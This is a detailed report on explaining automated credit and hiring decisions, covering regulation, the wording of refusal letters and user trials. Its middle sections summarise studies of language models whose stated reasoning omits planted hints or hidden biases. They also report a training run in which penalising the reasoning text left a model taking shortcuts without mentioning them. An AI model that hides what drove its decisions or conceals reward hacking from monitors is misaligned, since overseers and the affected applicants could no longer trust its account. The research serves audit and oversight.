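In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested whether the reason a model gives for rejecting an option affects its choice. The candidates were possible answers to general-knowledge questions about films and people. When a model rejected one because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. For comparison, he also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one of three sets of runs, the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than the irrelevant sentence did.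 In the other two, the difference was not significant.

An employer can catch some errors in the stated reasons by searching the CV, without running an experiment. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model had listed as missing.

### Reasons written afterwards

Small language models seem to be poor at describing how they make predictions. AlMarri and colleagues prompted four of them to state whether each feature would raise, lower or not affect a prediction, then compared the answers with the measured SHAP values. The tasks were predicting loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the renewal of financial licences. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the answers reflected the names of the features, such as "profit" or "liabilities", rather than how the models had used the figures.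 But the questions concerned features in general, so this is weak evidence about how well a model explains the refusal of a single application.

Larger models do better on a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a true explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on seven datasets, including income, heart disease and staff turnover. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

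Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, they gain 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, which counts as a gain of 20%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that is unavailable to other models.

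However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer, with a rate of about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In the income task, these failures were more common when the changed detail was education or occupation, but not when it was sex, race or age. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, which is different from hiding a prejudice.

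These results justify using the reason a model gives for its own decision as a lead to investigate, but not copying it into a refusal letter. A lender that copied such reasons into 10,000 refusal letters could send hundreds of badly misleading ones without knowing which ones. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) also treats a model's reasons for its credit predictions as unverified claims.

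### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning text is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model produces it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. One way to test whether the model used it is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part that was cut or changed.

Researchers more often plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggestion that a particular wrong answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of the best-known study of this kind, which Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

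Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was lowest for a hint that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%) and highest for an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%).

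DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found 59% for R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the gap between his result and Anthropic's to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. His overall figure rises from 69.7% to 82.6% when the same responses are classified by a different method. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "75% faithful" would therefore mean little without the details of the test.

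*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for lenders and employers. The researchers gave seven models 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Another model suggested facts that might influence the decisions. The researchers created two versions of each file, with and without the fact, and recorded whether the decision changed. They counted an influence as hidden if it was statistically significant and the fact appeared in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

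In the loan task, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the explanation for one decision was that the applicant's debts were too high, and the explanation for the other was that good credit outweighed them, though either would have seemed sensible on its own.

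In the hiring task, five of the seven models had a hidden bias toward women, and five had a hidden bias toward candidates who were identified as Black or had names suggesting they were. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. About a third of all detected effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. Roy and colleagues, who used other CVs and models, found little or no bias linked to names. A deployer cannot rely on either result and has to test its own system.

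Training can make the reasoning text less informative. Google gave an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the reasoning text as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the model's safety card.

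During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

A lender that penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's religion could get the same result, with religion no longer appearing in the reasoning but still influencing the decision. Reasoning text is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. The lender should investigate if the text shows that the model counted Ana's religion against her, but text that never mentions religion is only weak evidence that religion had no influence.

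### Evidence from inside the model

As a language model processes a file, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether these numbers contain particular information, such as an applicant's gender. Young mentions research that used probes to find information about an answer's correctness that did not appear in the reasoning text.

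A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model used it. To establish that it did, researchers alter the relevant activations and check whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks, whose CV dataset Arcuschin and colleagues reused, did this in 2025. They found patterns in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and removing them greatly reduced the differences in interview rates between groups.

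This kind of evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account, but it suits an audit better than a letter to Ana. The tester has to decide in advance which concepts to look for, and could easily miss one nobody thought of. A lender that reaches the model through a supplier's online service usually cannot see the activations. Even a clear result about gender would not show how her debts, income and missed payments rank as reasons for her refusal.

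### Let the model extract facts and a rule decide

The lender can avoid much of the problem by using the model only to read Ana's documents and fill in the four figures that the original formula needs. The formula then produces her score, and the lender can explain it as before.

The model may still misread a document. If it counted a payment that Ana had made on time as missed, she would lose 40 points. But she can check a figure much more easily than a recommendation, especially if the lender stores the passage that each figure came from. The approach works less well for requirements such as "good communication skills", where extracting the fact already involves a judgement. An employer could split such a requirement into narrower questions, but some judgement would remain.

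The lender should also be careful about letting a language model write the letter, even when a rule made the decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for refusals under seven sets of fixed rules, three of them based on American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets, so the family would have been refused again even after reducing them.

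In six of the seven sets of rules, when several reasons applied, correcting just one was almost never enough to change the decision. The explanations gave a true reason 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but the share that covered enough of the problem to make a different decision possible ranged from 23% to 99%. The leading commercial models reached at least 92% on this second measure. Weaker models did better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal. A second model asked to check whether the reasons were correct approved nearly all of the inadequate explanations. A strong model did catch them when asked whether acting on the explanation would change the decision.

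Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the decision rule. A short program can list every condition the family failed, and the language model can at most tidy the wording. A lender that uses a language model to turn SHAP values into prose should check each claim in the draft against those values. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluency can make an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

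### Remove what the explanation left out

A deployer that wants the model to keep making the recommendation can change the decision to fit the explanation. To do this, Luo and colleagues ask the model for an answer and its reasons, use a second model to delete from the case file every fact not mentioned in the reasons, and then submit the shortened file as a new case. The deployer uses only the second answer and its explanation.

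In a test with planted hints, the researchers measured the correlation between how much each part of a question affected the answer and how often the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. Simply telling the models to ignore the hints produced correlations of 0.48 and 0.57.

The method could remove Ana's name from the file if the model never gave it as a reason, but it could also remove a fact in her favour, such as a recent pay rise. It guarantees a complete explanation only if the second model deletes everything it should and the new explanation mentions the same facts as the old one. A lender that already knows which facts are irrelevant would find it simpler to leave them out from the start.

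### Keep a record and let a person decide

The other practical option is to use the model as a research assistant. It finds the relevant passages, and a loan officer decides. Roy and colleagues describe a design for CV screening that keeps the candidate's documents, the model's evaluation and the record of the assessment separate. For Ana's refusal, a useful record would include:

- the file exactly as the model received it
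- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the passages it cited for each requirement
- its full output, including any reasoning text
- the officer's decision and reasons

The reasoning text is worth saving because the final answer can omit a great deal. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

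The officer's reasons are true only if the officer made their own judgement. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them. It would be safer for the officer to read the cited passages and write down a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation. Otherwise the letter to Ana may contain the officer's guess at why the model recommended refusing her.

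### What regulators have said

Regulation B requires reasons to be accurate even when the lender writes them itself. Without this requirement, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a lender could give a harmless reason for a decision that was really based on a protected characteristic. The religion example shows how a language model could do this without anyone at the lender intending it. A lender that copied the model's paragraph into the notice would need evidence beyond the model's own output that the reasons were accurate.

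In the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leads to much the same conclusion. The AI Act is more favourable to systems that only extract facts. Its preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and a system that performs such a task can fall outside the high-risk category. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a lender could not rely on it for a model that assesses applicants and recommends whom to refuse.

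## Wording an explanation and testing it on readers

Ana's lender now has reasons that accurately describe how its model scored her. Compared with applicants who had narrowly passed, she lost 50 points for income, 40 for missed payments and 10 for her short time at her address, and gained 15 for her debt ratio. The lender still has to turn these figures into a letter that she can check, dispute or act on.

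### Choosing what to write

Take the missed payments first. A bad sentence would be:

> We declined your application because of your credit profile.

This is true, but it would be just as true of nearly everyone the lender refuses. A good version would be:

> The credit register shows that you missed the payments due on 3 March and 3 April 2026 on a store card. Each missed payment took 40 points off your score. If you can send us proof that you made either payment on time, we will score your application again.

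Ana can compare this with her bank statements, and if she has never had a store card, she will know at once that something is wrong. Huang and Grote think that asking people to confirm the recorded data is a much better way to find such errors than giving them a counterfactual.

Income and missed payments account for 90 of the 100 points that Ana lost. Her address contributed little, but the lender should probably include it because it adds only one sentence to the explanation and she may well want to dispute it. The lender should leave out her debt ratio, which helped her.

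A lender that applies separate pass-or-fail rules has less choice, because it needs to name every rule the applicant failed. Failing more than one may be common. Arunkumar V examined the American food assistance rules for a one-person household and found that 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a refusal break more than one rule. These combinations are theoretical, and real applicants may be spread very unevenly across them.

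Ana needs to know the pass mark of 480 to make sense of her score of 400. If she also knows that each missed payment took off 40 points, she can work out that correcting one would not be enough to pass. It is hard to see how she could use the pass mark to fake a payslip or a credit record, though the lender may worry that people will game the score if the pass mark is published.

To explain what would have changed the outcome, the lender could write that Ana would have passed with the same debt repayments and an income of about 3,080, or with an income of 2,500 and monthly repayments of 375. It could also say that its rules may change before she reapplies.

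An "even if" sentence can also save a rejected applicant the trouble of making a change that wouldn't alter the decision: "Even if we removed one missed payment, your score would be 440 and we would still refuse the loan." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) includes a user study of such sentences. In one scenario, a bank can tell a rejected applicant with four existing loans that she would still have been rejected with two.

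Sometimes there is no useful advice to give. Under the three sets of benefit rules that Arunkumar V examined, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons could be reversed only by changing something that nobody could reasonably ask the person to change. Admitting this is kinder than suggesting a change that will not work.

Advice should come after the reasons and never replace them. Huang and Grote point out that a person who wants to contest a decision often needs to know about things she cannot change, such as her race or age, but advice has to be about things she can change. Advice also implies that the decision was right and that it is up to her to improve.

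If no employee looked at the application, the lender should say so in the letter: "Our software calculated your score and refused the loan. No employee considered your application." If a loan officer did consider it, the lender should state what the officer read and whether he could have approved the loan. An applicant who reads "Our team carefully reviewed your application" can't tell which of these happened. In a comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, Thornhill asks for records of what a human decision-maker actually considered, made at the time. Without them, the person writing the letter would have to guess what the decision-maker considered.

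### How bad letters come back

Each kind of bad wording is likely to produce its own kind of complaint:

| Failure | What the lender might write | What it is likely to get back |
|---|---|---|
| Vague category | "Your credit history did not meet our criteria." | Requests for the real reason, and appeals that insist she is reliable without addressing any particular fact |
| Reason she cannot check | "External data lowered your score." | Demands for her data, and disputes sent to the wrong company |
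| Advice she cannot follow | "You would have qualified with no missed payments." | A complaint that she cannot change the past |
| Advice that is not enough | "A higher income would improve your chances." | A second application, a second refusal and an angrier complaint |

Vague answers led to the Berlin bank's fine and to CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Most people will not complain to a regulator or go to court, so a lender should not treat a lack of complaints as proof that its letters are clear. It can learn more by sorting the complaints it receives into these groups, and then rewrite whichever sentence causes the most.

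### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

A 2023 survey cited in *The explanation dialogues* found that only about a fifth of explanation methods had been evaluated in user studies.

A large exception comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, report an online randomised trial with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five credit decisions about invented applicants, knowing that an algorithm had helped to make them and could be wrong. Participants earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

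- The algorithm used incorrect data. It counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It relied too heavily on one fact. It refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of his available credit, because of a debt collection account.
- It ignored a relevant fact, an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first, the data list, showed all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them. The second showed only the factors the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the result for the data list and, for the other three, the difference from that result in percentage points.

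| | Data list | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted the reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

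Although people who learned more about the algorithm felt better informed and more able to challenge it, they judged its decisions less accurately. They were no worse at recognising correct decisions, but they accepted incorrect refusals more often. The trial measured confidence and satisfaction, not trust in the lender. A lender that surveyed only its customers' satisfaction would have chosen the explanation that led to the worst judgements.

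Belton and colleagues suspect that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. If Ana received the full table of points, she might likewise add them up, get 400 and conclude that the refusal was fair. The sharp drop when the researchers added the rule is consistent with this idea, but the trial was not designed to test it.

These results are not a good reason to send people less information. Every participant got some explanation, so the trial cannot show whether a bare refusal would have been worse. Participants also had the applicant's true details in front of them, which made incorrect data easier to spot than it would be for someone searching through old bank statements. The last two refusals were errors only because they conflicted with the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment, and a participant could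 reasonably think that a debt collection account was enough to refuse credit.

The lender could try adding a sentence about what it did not consider, such as "We did not take your savings into account." Participants found gaps in the rule hardest to notice, and this might draw Ana's attention to one. The trial did not test such a sentence.

### From spotting a mistake to changing the decision

The FCA trial ended when participants chose whether to challenge a decision, so it cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone win a challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that the usual technical explanations would help much. For example, LIME might indicate that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some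 applicants like her, but it doesn't establish that the model is wrong in her case.

They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- The lender used incorrect data, and correcting them would change the decision.
- It overlooked something about the applicant that would have outweighed the rest.
- Other models with equally good support disagree about her.

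This is an argument about what ought to persuade lenders, not a study of real appeals, but it has practical consequences for the letter. Ana can find the first kind of evidence if she sees the recorded facts, and she can supply the second if the lender invites her to. She can get the third only if the lender runs other models and tells her the results.

She also needs somewhere to send her evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts an appeal with unrealistic standards or no remedy as a failure even if it is formally available. The letter should therefore give a contact, a deadline and an account of what the reviewer can change.

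### What legal experts made of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* tested explanations on lawyers. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the team held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts imagined advising a bank whose model had refused a customer credit. They assessed the output of four explanation methods, each with a short description. They considered one customer whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and another whom it had rated wrongly.

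| Method | What the experts saw | Their main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the whole model | A chart of the factors that matter overall | Hard to understand, with nothing about the customer's own case |
| SHAP for one decision | Charts of the factors in this case | Some use for finding where to inquire further, but confusing and possibly misleading |
| DiCE | A table of changes that would reverse the decision | Helpful for understanding, and just over half thought it suitable for contesting, but poor for checking lawfulness |
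| LORE | One rule for the refusal and one for a different result | Opinions ranged from hardly helpful to fairly clear |

In the experts' view, none of the four clearly complied with the GDPR. They judged compliance largely by whether the customer could use the explanation to exercise her rights. One expert thought DiCE would make a customer happy because it showed her how to improve her creditworthiness, but found it no help in assessing discrimination. Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to the experts' answers.

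The experts wanted plain written text alongside or instead of the charts. Some wanted the bank's reasons for its decision as well as an account of how the model worked. In the interviews, one expert favoured a layered format that starts with a short answer and lets the reader click for more. For Ana, the first layer could give the outcome, the three reasons and how to challenge them, with the full table of points on a second page.

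The study collected nine questionnaires, only four of which covered LORE, too few to rank the methods. Most participants were academics, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The experts also judged something close to raw software output, which one of them called "a very good intermediate level before the final product". Their criticisms are a strong argument against pasting a SHAP chart into a letter, but they are weaker evidence about a well-written letter based on the same figures.

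### A small test before release

A lender can find confusing sentences by testing an explanation on a small group of readers. If a sentence misleads one reader in ten, the chance that it will mislead at least one of 30 readers is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The readers should resemble the lender's applicants and include people who struggle with numbers or are reading in a second language. Staff who work with the model are unsuitable because they already know too much about it.

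A test of Ana's letter could work like this:

1. **Prepare three invented files.** Each contains the applicant's own records and the lender's letter. One refusal is correct. In the second, the letter mentions a missed payment that the applicant's bank statements show she made. In the third, the lender has ignored large savings.
2. **Ask what readers would do.** They look at the files in random order, keep the letters in front of them and decide whether to accept or challenge each refusal, and on what grounds.
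3. **Check their understanding.** Who or what made the decision? Which factor counted most against the applicant? If one missed payment was an error, would correcting it be enough to get Ana the loan?
4. **Ask about confidence last.** A reader who is confident and wrong points to a worse problem than one who is unsure.
5. **Rewrite and repeat with new readers.** The lender should set its pass mark beforehand, such as 24 correct answers out of 30 for each question.

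The question about who made the decision is worth including, even though it may seem too easy. In the FCA trial, only 46% of people who saw the data list correctly identified the algorithm's role, which was to flag high-risk applicants for manual review. That figure fell by 12 percentage points when the exact rule was added. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) contains the trial's explanations and questions, which a lender could adapt.

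Thirty readers are too few to choose between two reasonably good versions, because chance variation would hide a difference of 3 percentage points. The lender can compare the versions later by sending each to some real applicants and counting successful corrections as well as complaints. In the UK, the FCA's rules already require firms to test and monitor their communications with consumers where appropriate.

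### Explanation or justification?

Some critics think better wording cannot solve the problem, because an account of the model is the wrong thing to give consumers. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe the thoughts or brain activity that led to her ruling. If she relies on an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

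He would therefore give Ana the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that leads to the refusal. He argues against sending her technical output, citing research, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP.

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations assume people can follow the causes of a decision and that some norm justifies it, while most machine-learning models offer only statistical inference. On this view, technical explanations may help auditors but are not enough to hold anyone legally accountable. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2024) argues that giving reasons should respect the person affected and improve the decision. It finds that explanation tools do neither, but are very good at making a system look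 authoritative, which its owners could abuse. The FCA trial gives this worry some support, since the people who saw the most detail accepted more bad refusals.

A lender can write a good justification without looking at the model. A judge's published reasons may also differ from her real motives, but a higher court can test them against the evidence and the law, while hardly anyone reviews a refusal letter. Huang and Grote discuss a related danger called "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker chooses, from many true counterfactuals, the ones that suit its interests. A justification written without looking at the model leaves even more room for this, because it need not be true of the model.

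Górski wants lenders to take the model into account. He suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with fixed rules to help keep it accurate. But if the letter leaves out how the lender's model treated her, Ana cannot tell whether the lender took these steps.

Suppose Ana's lender writes two letters. The technical one reads, "Reference score 485. Income −50, missed payments −40, time at address −10, debt ratio +15." The justification reads, "We must lend responsibly. Your income and payment record do not give us enough confidence that you could repay this loan."

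Suppose the formula also took 100 points off for Ana's postcode. The lender could still send the second letter unchanged, but an honest version of the first, technical letter would have to include the postcode, and Ana would have grounds for a serious complaint. The technical letter is clearly better on this test.

It does worse with the real formula. Ana can see that she lost 10 points because of her address, but not why a recent move should count against anyone, so she has no argument to answer. The justification fails here too, because it doesn't mention her address. Combining the two approaches would give her something to work with:

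> You have lived at your address for one year. This gave you 10 fewer points than the average applicant who narrowly passed. We count time at an address because past customers who had moved recently missed more payments. If there is something about your move that we should know, please tell us.

Ana could ask to see the evidence about past customers, or reply that she moved to be near a permanent job. Both would be objections to the lender's reasoning, and she could raise them even if every recorded fact about her was correct.

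The lender should first take the reasons from the model and then justify each one, without adding others that sound better. If nobody at the lender can honestly finish the sentence "We count time at an address because", the lender should remove that factor from the formula rather than just leave it out of the letter.

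## Explaining the model to reviewers, auditors and supervisors

Suppose Ana disputes the letter and an employee at the lender reviews her case. Like Ana, the reviewer needs to know that each missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, but he also has to judge whether the formula is reliable for someone like her. Internal auditors and bank supervisors have the broader task of deciding whether the lender should be using the formula at all.

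Reviewers, auditors and supervisors need to know how the model behaves overall, such as how many past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted. They might ask whether time at an address predicts default as well for 25-year-olds, who move often, as for 50-year-olds. They also need to know the model's limits. If the developer had data only on salaried employees, a reviewer should treat a taxi driver's score with caution. They also need a history of the model's versions and enough records to reproduce a past decision.

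### Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Suppose Ana's lender licenses its formula from a software company that used machine learning to set the weights. The AI Act then applies, and Articles 11, 13 and 14 place most of the duties on the software company, as developer. The EU has postponed these articles to December 2027 for credit scoring.

Under Article 11, the developer must write technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how much the parameters matter. The developer must also report accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and later changes, and include signed and dated test reports. The annex also requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers will need to interpret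 the system's outputs. For Ana's formula, one such measure might be a screen that shows her points beside the reference group's averages.

The developer writes this documentation for the authorities, who can demand to see it, but the Act does not entitle the lender to a copy. Perhaps no outsider will read the documentation before the system goes on sale, because developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. Hummel and colleagues describe self-assessment as one of two ways to certify a high-risk system, the other being assessment by an independent body.

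Article 13 requires the developer to give deployers, such as the lender, instructions for use and to make the system transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system produces only a score could argue that the system has no such ability to describe. The developer would still have to help the lender interpret the score, which is easier than explaining it. If the instructions state that one in eight people with a score of 400 defaults, a loan officer can interpret Ana's score without knowing why she got it.

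Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system in use be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It mentions interpretation tools but does not require a particular one. Hummel and colleagues, who studied the hospital bed system, point out that the Act mainly regulates developers and deployers and contains little that directly addresses the needs of users such as clinicians. The Act also does not require Ana's reviewer to write down why he agreed with the score, so the lender has to set that rule itself.

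### American guidance on model risk

When a bank uses a high-risk AI system to provide financial services in the EU, its financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act. Bank supervisors already had long experience of examining models. In the United States, the main guidance for fifteen years was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It dealt with "model risk", the losses and bad decisions that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one.

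SR 11-7 called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. Neither is easy when nobody understands the model. *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), describes a 2021 OCC handbook that dealt with explainability directly. When a model's design was hard to evaluate, the handbook expected someone to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

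Both texts are no longer in effect. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge but is much less strict elsewhere. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. Its passage on documentation is only a few lines long and does not specify what the documentation should contain.

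The new guidance comes closest to addressing explainability in its discussion of how to validate a model's design. It suggests that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could therefore follow the guidance while validating an opaque model by comparison alone.

Ana's formula might not count as a model. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it doesn't cover the formula if managers chose the weights by instinct. If a statistician estimated the weights from past loans, the formula has a theory behind it, but it may still not qualify because the definition also requires a "complex" method and the formula only adds five terms.

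The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2021 handbook and some 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It also announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not apply if the lender gave Ana's file to a language model. On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC (2026) uses that term for the technologies that American law has called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions but creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests that they match their controls to the harm a failure could do, however sophisticated the system is. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors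 a bank could consider when classifying a use by risk.

Examiners had nonetheless begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A bank that stopped documenting its models in April because the guidance is optional could have trouble answering examiners' questions.

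### Europe, Singapore and the insurance supervisors

European supervisors have been more explicit about explainability. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* reports that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024. FINMA looks more closely at models when a firm has to justify their decisions to clients, employees, auditors or the supervisor itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in those cases FINMA examines what drives the results and how the model behaves under different conditions. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority treats poor explainability as one of the things that make a model complex, and firms must manage complex models more strictly.

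Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold need results that are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's estimate can look wrong to an experienced banker but turn out to be better than the traditional one. Taken literally, the rule would then favour the worse estimate.

Insurance supervisors have the most detailed advice. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on AI, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially when they affect customers or solvency, and should give auditors and supervisors more technical detail than they give policyholders. An insurer could use a complex model only to test a traditional one, or deploy it with a tool such as SHAP or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations,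 it could consider a simpler model.

Singapore's central bank (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. They take effect a year later, and firms can introduce them in phases, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms must assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. Under older MAS principles, customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In 2024, MAS observed that firms lacked established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. It plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

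### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Would any supervisor accept a less explainable model because it predicts better? Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that they should, under strict conditions, but they do not cite a supervisor that already grants such a waiver. The paper gives its authors' views and binds nobody. They would allow a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard only if:

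- its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models
- it misses the standard by a limited amount, judged against the risk of its use
- the firm, and possibly outsiders, frequently test whether its results are stable
- the firm adds safeguards such as closer human oversight, better data controls and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm customers or the firm, it can stop using the model quickly if a flaw appears

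For capital calculations they would be stricter still, limiting such models to certain kinds of loan or setting a higher minimum for the result.

Suppose Ana's lender compares its formula with a boosted tree model on 10,000 past borrowers. Of the 8,000 borrowers the formula ranks safest, 4.0% defaulted, compared with 3.9% of the 8,000 the tree model ranks safest. That difference of eight borrowers would not justify a waiver. If the tree model's figure were 3.0% in several years, including a recession, the lender would have a reasonable case for one.

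Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban on such models could make banks worse at managing risk and serving customers. But they also cite a Canadian report that complex models do not always predict better, which is also Rudin's view. In addition, the lender's test does not show how well either model judges people like Ana, because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved.

The insurance supervisors' paper contains the closest thing to an existing exception. Under it, an insurer that cannot make a highly complex system explainable enough should consider documented guardrails and human oversight, and better performance is not a condition. The new American guidance sets no explainability standard, so no exception is needed.

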